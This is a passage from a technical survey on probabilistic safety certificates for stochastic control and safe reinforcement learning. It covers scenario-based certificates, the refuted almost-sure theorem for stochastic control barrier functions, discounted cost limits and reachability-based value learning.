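All of these calculations require the noise distribution to compute the expected value of B. Wu and colleagues, whose 2026 paper linked lasting safety to robust invariant sets, also give a method for noise with an unknown distribution. It requires the exact dynamics, the range of the noise and independent noise samples.

The method has two parts. The first finds a robust invariant set R inside the safe set, which takes only the dynamics and the noise range. The second looks for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set and grows by a factor γ > 1 at every step until the system enters R. This function works in the opposite direction to a barrier, with high values where the system is safest. Let h_max be its largest value on the part of the safe set outside R. A run that starts with h ≥ β and keeps up the growth must enter R within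 K steps, where

K = 1 + log(h_max/β)/log γ, rounded down.

It can't leave the safe set on the way, because h stays positive.

Demanding this growth for every possible disturbance often leaves no suitable h. Wu and colleagues demand it only for M sampled disturbances, but at every state outside R. They choose h from functions with m adjustable coefficients, such as polynomials of a fixed degree. A theorem from the field of scenario optimisation then applies. If

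M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then with confidence at least 1 − δ, a new disturbance also produces the required growth with probability at least 1 − ε. The reason is that a small number of the samples, at most about m, determine the best h, and the others act as a test of it.

The probability of K successful steps in a row is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. After that the system is in R and stays there, so (1 − ε)ᴷ is also a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. The risk of ε per step applies to at most K steps, whereas the same risk at every step forever would make failure certain.

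The safety bound is a probability over future runs of the system, while δ is the chance that an unlucky set of samples produced a false certificate. Wu and colleagues use ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001. A degree-four polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, and their implementation adds one more adjustable number. With these values, the formula requires 1,528 samples. Reducing δ to one in a million would add only about 460.

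In their disc example, they certify up to 87% of the safe disc, compared with 10% for the largest robust invariant set alone. The certified chance of staying safe forever is 97% for starting states with K = 1, 86% for K = 5 and 63% for K = 15. At a distance of 0.45 from the centre, K = 2 and the certified chance is 94%, which is again cautious, since the true chance is above 99.99%. An earlier method by some of the same authors certifies only finite horizons, and its bound from the same state falls below 5% after 100 steps.

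For the predator–prey model, the certified region covers 94% of the safe disc. When Wu and colleagues deliberately used an invariant set covering 12% of the disc instead of 66%, the certified region shrank only to 89%. So the method can work with an invariant set much smaller than the largest one. They also checked the one-step condition at 100,000 states with 1,000 disturbances each. At every state, it held for more than 99.6% of the disturbances, compared with the 97% guaranteed by the theorem.

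Across nine test systems with two to six dimensions, the regions with a certified chance of at least 80% of staying safe cover between 19% and 98% of the safe set. The 19% is for the six-dimensional system and doesn't reflect its actual risk. A coordinate of that system can grow only if the noise is more than 20 standard deviations from zero, so the system stays safe from practically every starting point in the safe set. The bound is low because the factor (1 − 0.03)ᴷ includes a 3% risk for every step on the way to R.

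The samples support only the claim that the system reaches R. The claim that it then stays in R forever depends entirely on the assumed range of the noise, which samples cannot confirm. Under constant Gaussian noise, no such set R exists, so the method does not apply.

### Constraining the long-term probability itself

A controller could also directly use the probability of staying safe. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) computes in advance F(x), the probability that the system stays safe for the next H units of time from state x, under either a given controller or the safest possible one. During operation, the controller takes only actions that keep F from falling too fast in expectation.

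Let 1 − ε be the required probability. The smaller the margin F − (1 − ε), the less F may fall on average. When the margin is zero, F must not fall on average, and when it is negative, F must rise on average. A controller can apply this constraint quickly because it covers only the next instant, but F itself contains information about the more distant future.

They prove that if F starts above 1 − ε and the controller always meets the constraint, then the expected value of F is at least 1 − ε at every later time. The probability, evaluated at the start, that the system stays safe during any one window of length H is therefore also at least 1 − ε. Like other bounds that apply separately at each time, this one limits the probability of ever failing only if failures are permanent.

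If failures are permanent, no controller can maintain the guarantee forever under constant Gaussian noise, so the constraint must eventually become impossible to meet. Wang and colleagues work in continuous time, where this problem appears even when recovery is possible. Once a run is well outside the safe set, F is zero at its current state and all nearby states, so no action can immediately increase F. The theorem assumes that this never happens.

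The simulations compare the new controller with three others that use short-sighted safety conditions. The system starts at 3, drifts randomly on a line and has to stay above 1. In one test, each controller takes the riskiest action that its condition permits. The new controller kept the average of F close to 0.9, but with the other three it fell well below that.

In a second system, the controls stop working once the state reaches 1.5, and a steady drift then carries it out of the safe set. States between 1 and 1.5 are still in the safe set but almost certain to leave it. The new controller kept the average of F near 0.8, while the average dropped to zero under the other three. A condition on the next moment doesn't account for this region unless the designer builds it into the barrier, but F includes it automatically.

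This approach is closely related to the barrier methods because, over an infinite horizon, 1 − F would be the exact chance of ever failing, which is the best possible barrier function. Wang and colleagues numerically estimate the exact probability over a finite window. A barrier is a cruder substitute, but a designer can prove it is valid.

### What limits the size of the problem

Grids quickly become too large to check as the number of state variables grows. With 1,000 points along each axis, a grid has a million points in two dimensions and a trillion in four. The learner of Žikelić and colleagues therefore penalises steep networks, because a flatter V allows a coarser grid. Requiring a higher probability p makes V steeper, since V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the starting states and the unsafe set, which means reaching 1,000 for p = 99.9%. The tighter bound in the follow-up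 paper helps mainly by lowering the value V must reach at the unsafe set.

Polynomial methods don't need a grid, but the number of coefficients grows with both the dimension and the degree. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 210 in six. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, this increase raises the required number of samples from 1,528 to about 14,500, and each sample adds a constraint to the optimisation. Wu and colleagues used degree two for their six-dimensional system, and the computation took about nine minutes on a desktop computer. In the disc example with ε = 0.15, raising the degree from four to eight increased the computing time from 21 seconds to 17 minutes.

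Certifying a small risk from samples takes many samples, even in low dimensions. K is at least 1 for any start outside R, so the guarantee cannot exceed 1 − ε. A guarantee of 99.9% therefore requires ε to be at most 0.001, which takes about 46,000 samples for the degree-four polynomial in two variables.

Estimating F by simulation is similarly demanding. Wang and colleagues use 10,000 simulated trajectories for each estimate. If the true chance of failure is 0.1%, only about ten of them fail. The controller also needs accurate values of F and its slope at every state it might visit.

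## A continuous-time safety theorem that failed

A controller that runs in real time needs a safety test it can apply to the present state in milliseconds, without a grid or a simulation. Such tests exist for continuous-time systems without noise. Clark (2020) extended one of them to systems with noise in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, but the paper's safety theorem is false. It states that any controller that passes the test at every instant keeps the system safe forever with probability one. *Automatica* published the paper in 2021, and other researchers built on the theorem for two years before a short note disproved it.

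### The condition and the counterexample

The stochastic differential equation dx = a(x) dt + σ(x) dW describes a state that moves continuously while noise disturbs it at every instant. Over a short time dt, the state drifts by a(x) dt on average, and the noise adds a normally distributed change with variance σ(x)² dt. With no drift and σ = 1, the state follows Brownian motion.

Let h be a smooth function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Clark calls h a zero control barrier function if, at every state inside the safe set, some control action makes the expected rate of change of h at least −h. In one dimension the condition is

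h′(x)a(x) + ½h″(x)σ(x)² ≥ −h(x).

The controller influences the drift a(x). At each instant it solves a small optimisation problem to find the action that minimises its objective while satisfying the inequality.

The condition works without noise because if h never falls at a rate greater than its current value, it decays no faster than e^(−t) and never reaches zero. With noise, the condition limits only how fast h falls on average, and the average of h can stay positive even when h crosses zero in many runs.

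*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem with plain Brownian motion. Let the safe set be x ≥ 0 and let h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is never below −x in the safe set, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 crosses zero by time 1 with probability 32%, by time 100 with probability 92%, and eventually with probability one.

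The running example is a counterexample too. If we observe the system dx = −0.693x dt + 1.36 dW once per unit of time, we get exactly x' = 0.5x + w with standard normal w. For the safe set [−4, 4], take h = 16 − x². Its expected rate of change is 1.39x² − 1.85, which exceeds −h at every safe state. At the edges, h even rises at an average rate of about 20. The system still leaves [−4, 4] with probability one, after about 230 units of time on average. (The earlier figure of 1,950 steps is longer because it misses brief excursions between steps.)

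### Where the proof broke

Clark's proof compares h with a simpler process U that starts at a small level θ. While h is above θ, U stays constant. While h is below θ, U has the same noise as h and a constant drift of −θ. The drift of h is then at least −h, which is at least −θ, so it seems that h can never fall below U. A martingale inequality then shows that U is unlikely to fall far below zero by any given time, and a small enough θ makes this as unlikely as desired.

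To prove that h stays above U, Clark used induction over the successive times at which h crosses θ, first down, then up, and so on. This covers the whole time axis only if the crossing times grow without limit. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in every interval starting at that moment, however short. All later crossing times in the sequence therefore equal the first, and the induction covers only the time up to that first crossing.

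Each omitted crossing raises U relative to h by a vanishingly small amount, but together these increases add up to a positive quantity, half the local time of h at θ. U can therefore end up above h.

Clark's paper used the theorem to prove three others, so those proofs are also invalid. Two of the three cover systems in which the control affects h only indirectly, and the third covers systems with noisy sensors.

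### Barriers that grow without bound

Clark's paper also gives a safety guarantee for reciprocal barriers, which still holds. A reciprocal barrier B is finite inside the safe set and grows without bound at the edge, as 1/h does. Its expected rate of change must be at most α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Clark had proved this guarantee with the same faulty induction. When So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample to the guarantee, they wrote a new proof that takes the local time into account.

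A shorter argument works if α(h) never exceeds some constant c, as in a bounded safe set. The expected value of B rises by at most c per unit of time, so the chance that B reaches a level K by time t is at most (B(x₀) + ct)/K, as in the c-martingale bound for discrete time. Because the state moves continuously, B must pass through every level K before the state reaches the edge. Since K can be arbitrarily large, the chance of reaching the edge by time t is zero. This holds for every t, so the chance of ever reaching the edge is also zero.

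The argument fails in discrete time because a system with Gaussian noise can leave the safe set in one step from any state, however large the finite value of B at that state.

### How strong the push must be

Let μ be the drift of h and v the variance that the noise adds to h per unit of time. For B = 1/h, the reciprocal condition becomes

μ ≥ v/h − h²α(h).

So and colleagues propose this as the corrected version of Clark's condition. The new term v/h means the inward drift must grow without bound near the edge, unless the noise fades there.

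Even an unbounded push does not always keep h from reaching zero. Lemma 12 of So and colleagues covers systems in which μ/v = γ/hᵖ, with γ positive. If p is below 1 and the noise does not fade, h reaches zero with positive probability. If p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2, or if p is above 1, h never reaches zero.

A rough calculation shows why 1/h is the critical rate. At distance h from the edge, the noise takes a time of about h²/v to move the state by h. In that time the drift moves the state by μh²/v, which is comparable to h only if μ/v is at least of order 1/h.

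The threshold of 1/2 comes from a function s(h) whose expected rate of change is zero. This requires s′μ + ½s″v = 0, and for μ/v = γ/h a solution is s′ = h^(−2γ). Since s is constant on average, a system that starts at h reaches a lower level a before a higher level b with probability

(s(b) − s(h))/(s(b) − s(a)).

As a goes to zero, s(a) goes to minus infinity exactly when 2γ ≥ 1, and the probability then goes to zero.

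The table applies this formula to systems that start at h = 1:

| Drift divided by noise variance | Falls to 0.01 before rising to 100 | Falls to 0 before rising to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1/(4h) | 91% | 90% |
| 1/√h | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| 1/(2h) | 50% | 0 |
| 1/h | 1.0% | 0 |

With a ratio of 1/√h, 9.2% of runs reach the edge even though the push becomes infinite there. With a ratio of 1/(2h), no run reaches the edge, but half come within 0.01 of it, so safety with probability one does not guarantee any margin. Lemma 12 also includes the claim that h stays above some positive level forever, but its proof supports this only for p = 1 and γ above 1/2.

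Brownian motion in d dimensions illustrates the threshold. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, note that its distance h from the origin has drift (d − 1)/(2h) and unit noise. In two dimensions γ is exactly 1/2, and the path comes arbitrarily close to the origin but never hits it.

### Limited force and control at intervals

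Real actuators have a maximum force, so μ/v stays bounded if the noise does not fade near the edge of the safe set. The system then has a positive probability of exit from every safe state. If the safe set is also bounded, the probability of exit within a fixed time has a positive lower bound that holds for all safe states, so failure is certain by the block argument.

Wang, Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with the system dx = (x + u) dt + σ dW, which must stay below 1. Without noise, u = −1 is enough to hold the system at the boundary. With noise, the reciprocal condition requires a push that grows in proportion to σ²/h, where h is the distance to the boundary. For σ = 1, that is roughly 100 at h = 0.01 and 1,000 at h = 0.001.

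Digital controllers face a further problem because they hold each action until the next update. In the running example, even the minimum γ of 1/2 requires an inward drift of about 920 at a distance of 0.001 from the edge. If the controller holds that drift for 0.01 units of time, it moves the state by 9.2, more than the width of the safe set.

A gentler push does not solve this, because between updates the noise adds a normally distributed disturbance that the controller cannot observe. The system again has the form x' = x + u + w, so failure is certain even with unlimited force. Mestres, Werner and colleagues therefore design discrete-time controllers in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) that guarantee safety with a chosen probability over a finite number of steps. They tested them on a four-legged robot.

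Clark's original condition also gives a finite-time guarantee. While the system is safe, the expected value of eᵗh cannot fall. If h never exceeds h_max, the chance of staying safe until time t is therefore at least

(h(x₀)/h_max) e^(−t).

Wang, Meng and colleagues had already used zero barriers to get an exponentially shrinking bound of this kind in 2021, and they did not claim that zero barriers give lasting safety. The bound is very weak. For the running example started at 0, the chance of surviving 10 units of time that it guarantees is below 0.01%, while the true chance is above 95%.

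They propose a stricter condition under which h must not fall on average at all. This is Ville's condition for the score 1 − h/h_max, so the chance of staying safe forever is at least h(x₀)/h_max. However, a system that is certain to fail cannot meet this condition throughout the safe set.

### What later researchers did with the theorem

Before Clark's theorem was refuted, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) pointed out in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* that the theorem conflicted with the results of Wang, Meng and colleagues. They gave an example of a controller that meets Clark's condition but lets the state leave the safe set. They concluded that safety with probability one generally requires either noise that vanishes at the edge of the set or control that grows without bound there, and derived a condition very close to the later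 correction.

So and colleagues list five papers that had relied on the false guarantee. Van Wijk's *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (2023), written in the same month as the refutation, already uses the corrected condition and reports that the original work had more than 50 citations. In one of its examples, a firm limits its advertising to keep its market share below an antitrust ceiling.

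Vahs and Tumova, who wrote two of the five papers, later adopted the correction too. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) applies it to simulated underwater robots that track or avoid a moving object whose position is known only roughly. The controller runs about 1,000 times per second, but the probability-one theorem assumes continuous control and enough force to satisfy the condition at every state.

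The false claim also reappeared in *FESSNC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. It presents a method for training neural-network controllers that is meant to guarantee safety with probability one. Its safety theorem requires the expected rate of change of h to be at least −α(h), for some increasing α with α(0) = 0. Clark's condition is the case α(h) = h.

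An example elsewhere in the same paper contradicts the theorem. Zhang and colleagues show that systems such as dx = −x dt + x dW exceed any given level with positive probability, even though they converge to zero. On the safe set [−1, 1] with h = 1 − x², the expected rate of change of h is x², so this system meets the theorem's condition. But it leaves the safe set with probability 12.5% when it starts at 0.5.

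Their proof fails for a different reason from Clark's. It averages over only the runs that leave the safe set, but treats the noise in those runs as if it still had mean zero, when it tends to push outwards. The controller had a 100% safety rate in their bicycle simulations, but a simulation of a few seconds cannot confirm a guarantee for all time.

Wang, Teter and colleagues (2025) achieve lasting safety differently in *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion*. They derive how the uncontrolled system moves when conditioned never to leave the safe set, then look for a controller that reproduces this motion. The conditioning adds a drift of v times the slope of ln ψ, where ψ is the continuous counterpart of the eigenvector that compares states' chances of long-term survival. Near a smooth edge, ψ is proportional to the distance h, so the added drift is about v/h, which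 corresponds to γ = 1 and is well above the threshold.

Wang, Teter and colleagues say that their test is necessary and sufficient, and that it finds all controllers that guarantee safety. Lemma 12 shows that this claim is too strong, since half as much push near the edge also works. A system whose controls act only near the edge could also be kept safe, but it would fail their test if the required drift is nonzero further inside.

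Research on finite horizons also continues. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) describes the probability of staying safe until a fixed time as the solution of a partial differential equation, and uses this equation to derive a barrier condition that bounds the probability of leaving the safe set before that time.

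## What cost limits in reinforcement learning guarantee

Barrier methods need a model of how the system moves, or at least the range of its noise. A reinforcement-learning program often has neither, so its designers express safety as a cost that the program observes at every step, alongside the reward. For example, the cost might be 1 when a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with such a cost and a limit d. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost at or below d.

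Most algorithms multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. They raise the weight while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lower it while the policy stays below. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policy is safe only asymptotically, once learning has converged. Even then, what the limit implies about the chance of ever failing depends on how the designer adds up costs from different times.

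### Average and total cost

Some CMDPs limit the long-run average cost per step. If each unsafe step costs 1, this average is the fraction of time the system spends outside the safe set. The Gaussian version of the running example, if it keeps running after each excursion, meets a limit of 0.001 on this average too, yet it leaves the safe set infinitely often. Even a limit of zero allows infinitely many violations. A system that is unsafe at every step whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) has 1,000 violations in its first million steps, but its average cost tends to zero.

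If failure is permanent, the long-run average cost depends on whether the cost is incurred once or at every step after the failure. Suppose a drone's only cost is 1 at the moment it crashes. Its long-run average cost is zero under every policy, including one that is certain to crash it. If the cost is instead 1 at every step from the crash onwards, the expected long-run average equals the probability that the drone ever crashes.

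Guarantees about learning often have the same weakness. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, prove that their algorithm's total constraint violation over n episodes grows at most in proportion to √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode therefore approaches zero as n increases, but the total can grow without limit. Cautious episodes can also offset dangerous ones in that total.

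A limit on the expected total cost is stronger. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 0.05 keeps the chance of ever failing at or below 5%, by Markov's inequality, but a limit of 25 doesn't restrict that chance at all. If the first unsafe step costs 1 and later ones cost nothing, the expected total cost equals the chance of ever failing.

Chow and colleagues limit the expected total cost, without discounting, to d. They enforce this limit at each step using a non-negative function L of the state, which acts as a budget. At every state, the current cost plus the expected value of L at the next state must be at most the current value of L. Adding up these inequalities along a run shows that the expected total cost is at most L(x₀), so the limit is met if L(x₀) ≤ d. If unsafe states cost 1 and safe states cost 0, L is a barrier function, because it is at least 1 on the unsafe set and its expected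 value never rises.

However, they assume that every run ends within a fixed number of steps, because training runs usually have a time-out. The guarantee covers only the steps before the run ends. Without a time-out, no policy could meet any finite limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in the Gaussian example, because every step adds at least 0.000063 to that number.

### Discounting as a random clock

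The most common limit applies to the discounted cost, a sum in which the cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1. This sum stays finite even if costs recur forever. If the only cost is 1, at the first failure, then a run that fails at step T has a discounted cost of γᵀ, and a run that never fails has a discounted cost of zero.

Now imagine a clock, independent of the system, that survives each step with probability γ. It is still running at step T with probability γᵀ. Averaging over all runs gives

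E[γᵀ] = P(the system fails before the clock stops).

Discounting by γ amounts to assuming a mission of random length that lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If every unsafe step has cost 1, the discounted cost is the expected number of unsafe steps during the mission. A limit on the discounted cost therefore also limits the chance of failure during the mission.

For a system with a constant per-step risk q, the discounted cost is

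qγ/(1 − γ + qγ).

The table gives this value for three systems that are certain to fail: the one with q = 0.001, and the Gaussian example started at 0 under each of two policies.

| Discount factor γ | Mean clock life, in steps | Risk of 0.001 per step | Example, u = −0.5x | Example, u = −x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

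With γ = 0.99, all three systems meet a cost limit of 0.1. As γ approaches 1, the discounted cost approaches the chance of ever failing, but it gets close only when the clock usually runs longer than the system takes to fail.

A discounted limit d still bounds the risk over a fixed number of steps. Every failure by step H contributes at least γᴴ to the discounted cost, so

P(T ≤ H) ≤ d/γᴴ.

For d = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 27% at 100 steps and passes 100% at step 230. No better bound is possible in general. A system that always runs safely for 229 steps and then crashes at step 230 has a discounted cost of 0.099, which is within the limit.

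Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies by their probability of ever failing. Suppose one policy fails at the first step with probability 5% and otherwise never fails, while another always fails at step 500. With γ = 0.99, their discounted costs are about 0.05 and 0.007, so a limit of 0.01 allows the policy that always fails and rules out the other.

For a finite mission, though, a discounted limit can be the right choice. If a delivery robot finishes its round with probability 1% at each step, whatever its state, then γ = 0.99 describes the mission exactly. For a fixed mission of H steps, a designer can keep the chance of failure at or below δ by setting γ = 1 − 1/H and d = δγᴴ. For a 1% limit over 1,000 steps, this gives γ = 0.999 and d = 0.0037. Under constant Gaussian noise, a policy can meet a discounted limit even though every policy eventually fails with probability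 1.

The choice of γ often has little to do with the mission. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) both define the CMDP with a single γ for reward and cost. A γ chosen to make the reward easy to learn then also determines how far ahead the safety limit reaches.

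When the cost limit is exactly zero, discounting makes no difference, because the discounted cost is zero only if the system fails with probability zero. Ganai and colleagues prove this for the cost they use. But a policy that meets a zero limit is hard to learn. A policy's cost can never be below zero, so the algorithm never lowers the penalty weight on cost and keeps raising it after every violation. When Ganai and colleagues ran a standard algorithm of this kind with a zero limit, it produced few violations but earned almost no reward.

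### Learning the safe set

Another line of work replaces the sum of costs with the worst moment of the run. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control method that computes the states from which a system can avoid danger. Let g(x) be a safety margin that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside, such as 4 − |x| in the running example. In a system without randomness, let V(x) be the lowest margin on the path from x under the policy that maximizes this lowest margin. The system can stay safe forever from x if V(x) is positive, but not if V(x) is negative.

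The lowest margin is either the present one or the lowest one still to come. So V satisfies the safety Bellman equation

V(x) = min{g(x), max V(x')},

where the maximum is over the available actions and x' is the next state.

This equation has too many solutions, including any constant below the lowest possible margin, as Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) note in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Iterating from V = g gives the right solution, but a wrong start can lead to a wrong one. Learning programs usually start from arbitrary guesses, and they use temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate at one state using the estimate at the next. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the convergence guarantee for this kind of learning requires the update to be a contraction.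 A contraction brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor, so it has exactly one solution, and repeating the update reaches it from any start.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore added a discount:

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{g(x), max V(x')}.

With a discount factor γ, each update multiplies the distance between two estimates of the value function by at most γ. The learned values were checked against analytic and numerical solutions, and safe sets were learned for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Later papers still rely on such a discount, including *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026).

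The discount makes the safe set too large. It replaces part of the minimum with the present margin, which is never lower, so the discounted V is never below the true one. Take a truck without brakes that is k steps from a cliff, with margin 1 before the fall and −1 ever after. Its true value is −1, but the discounted equation gives

V = 1 − 2γᵏ.

For γ = 0.99, V is positive when the fall is 69 or more steps away, so the method classes the truck as safe even though it is certain to fall. For γ = 0.999, the same happens when the fall is 693 or more steps away. A margin that shrinks as the truck approaches the cliff would lower V and give an earlier warning.

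With these two margins, the formula extends to random systems if the equation uses the expected value of V at the next state. It becomes V = 1 − 2E[γᵀ], so V is positive exactly when the discounted failure cost is below 0.5. With a margin of −9 after a failure, the threshold would be 0.1. In the Gaussian example under u = −0.5x, V at the centre is about 0.9 for γ = 0.99 and about −0.7 for γ = 0.9999, so changing only γ reclassifies the starting state from safe to unsafe.

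Akametalu and colleagues, who had introduced an earlier discounted version, show how to correct the error. Suppose the system fails within H steps from any state where failure is unavoidable, and let L be the largest possible margin. Then every state with V above L(1 − γᴴ) is safe. They tested the continuous-time form of this rule on a cart that had to keep its position and speed within limits, with a bound of 2 time units on the time to failure. The threshold was 18% of L at a discount rate of 0.1 and 33% at a rate of 0.2, and the lower rate gave a tighter estimate of the safe set. The correction needs a bound on the time to failure, which the designer may not have.

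*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) instead discounts the margin, so V is the lowest value of γᵗg along the path. Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, and the update is still a contraction. In the truck example, V is −γᵏ, which is always negative. But over an infinite horizon, every path that stays safe has a value of exactly 0, because the discounted margin shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.99, a truck 500 steps from the cliff has a value of −0.007, and a small error in a learned V could hide the difference from 0. The theory also covers only systems without randomness.

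Rao and colleagues learn the task and safety values together. Their update caps an action's task value at its safety value, so a large reward cannot make up for a low margin. In simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, the trained policies had almost no violations. Rao and colleagues read the safe set from the safety value in the limit as γ approaches 1. Their convergence proof needs γ below 1, however, so any fixed γ leaves the same gap.

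### From certain outcomes to probabilities

Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) uses the worst violation along a path to set a policy's objective. In states from which it can stay safe, the policy maximises reward without any violation. In all other states, it minimises the worst violation. This works for deterministic systems and policies, where each state has only one future under a given policy.

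In a random system, the worst violation varies from run to run, and its expected value does not obey the simple recursion that takes the larger of the present violation and the expected worst future violation. Suppose the present violation has size 1, and the worst future violation is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The worst violation overall is then 1 or 2, which averages 1.5. The recursion gives 1, because the present violation and the expected worst future violation are both 1.

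Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, avoids this problem by recording only whether a violation occurs. Let φ(x) be the probability that the system, starting from x, is ever unsafe. This probability is the best possible barrier function, and its one-step recursion is exact even in a stochastic system.

RESPO gives weight 1 − φ* to maximising reward subject to zero cost and weight φ* to minimising the discounted sum of costs, where φ* is the value of φ under a safest policy. In a state where a violation is almost unavoidable, the policy therefore concentrates on limiting the damage and getting back to safer states. RCRL lacks this incentive because it counts only the worst violation, however many smaller ones occur.

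The version of RESPO used in training reintroduces a discount. To make the update a contraction, it moves the estimate at each safe state towards γ times the estimate at the next state. It therefore learns E[γᵀ], where T is the time of the first failure, instead of the chance of ever failing. E[γᵀ] is the chance of failing before a random stopping time, where the process has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step.

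In the Gaussian example, the method is usable only because of this discount. Every policy eventually fails, so φ* is 1 everywhere and the exact objective would give the reward no weight. With γ = 0.99, the learned risk at the centre is about 0.006 under the safest policy, so the reward has a weight of about 99.4%. However, the policy then acts as if the system were almost perfectly safe, even though it is certain to fail.

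Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with eight other methods on six simulated robot tasks, with up to 76 observed variables. RESPO generally earned the most reward among the safety methods while keeping violations low, and it had no violations in HalfCheetah, a running task. On a task with moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. When two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time, RESPO was the only method shown that kept them off the walls. All these runs were finite. The convergence proof also assumes a maximum run length, and it guarantees only a locally optimal policy.

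### Looking further ahead

One-step updates are slow to carry information about a failure back to earlier steps. If a robot falls at step 100, the first update changes only the estimate at step 99, the next one can change step 98, and so on. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks ahead a random number of steps n. Its target is the worst safety signal seen in those n steps, or the current estimate at the end of them if that is worse.

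After each step, the look-ahead continues with probability λ, so its mean length is 1/(1 − λ). That is 2 steps for λ = 0.5, 20 for λ = 0.95 and 100 for λ = 0.99. The target includes the estimate at the end only with probability δⁿ, for some δ below 1, and otherwise ignores it. This makes the update a contraction, with a factor equal to the average of δⁿ:

δ(1 − λ)/(1 − λδ).

The main experiments use λ = δ = 0.99, which makes the factor about 0.5. Each full round of updates therefore at least halves the largest error, whereas the one-step method with γ = 0.99 is guaranteed to reduce it by only 1%.

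As λ approaches 1, the result approaches the true undiscounted value, while δ can stay fixed. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage over ordinary discounting, where γ controls both accuracy and stability. For any fixed λ below 1, however, the horizon remains finite. In the truck example with λ = δ = 0.99, the method detects the danger up to 166 steps before the fall, compared with 68 for the one-step method. More than 166 steps before the fall, it classes the truck as safe.

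They tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. The tasks were to predict falls on flat and rough ground, and to predict both falls and collisions with thrown balls. The table compares the method at λ = 0.99 with one-step discounted learning, whose γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. "Warning time" is the average share of the time before a failure during which the program had already predicted it. Among states followed by a failure, "missed danger" is the share that the program classed as safe.

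| Task | Warning time, λ-reachability | Warning time, one-step | Missed danger, λ-reachability | Missed danger, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 99.98% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 98% | 22% | 6% | 60% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 99% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

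The simulated results mainly show that the longer look-ahead learns faster. Every method had 2,000 training steps, and with λ = 0 the new method did about as badly as the one-step baseline. The comparison does not show what the one-step method would learn after much longer training.

On the real robot, the program still missed a fifth to almost a third of the dangerous states. For balance on flat ground, λ = 0.5 worked slightly better than 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make distant predictions from simulation unreliable, whereas the balls moved smoothly and a motion-capture system tracked them accurately. They recommend a look-ahead close to the usual time to failure.

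The experiments also can't test safety over an infinite horizon. If a run ended safely, the researchers assumed the robot would have stayed safe forever. Training looked ahead only to the end of each recording, which they acknowledge can bias the result.

### Actions that can never be allowed

If some policy can avoid failure with certainty, a program can learn which actions to rule out without estimating any probabilities. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study finite decision processes with a damage signal that is 1 after an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. They require the total damage to be zero with probability one. This is equivalent to requiring zero expected total damage, or zero damage at every step with probability one.

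The program keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action. All entries start at 0. An entry changes to minus infinity if the action causes damage or leads to a state where every action's entry is already minus infinity. It never changes back, because a single bad outcome proves that the action carries some risk.

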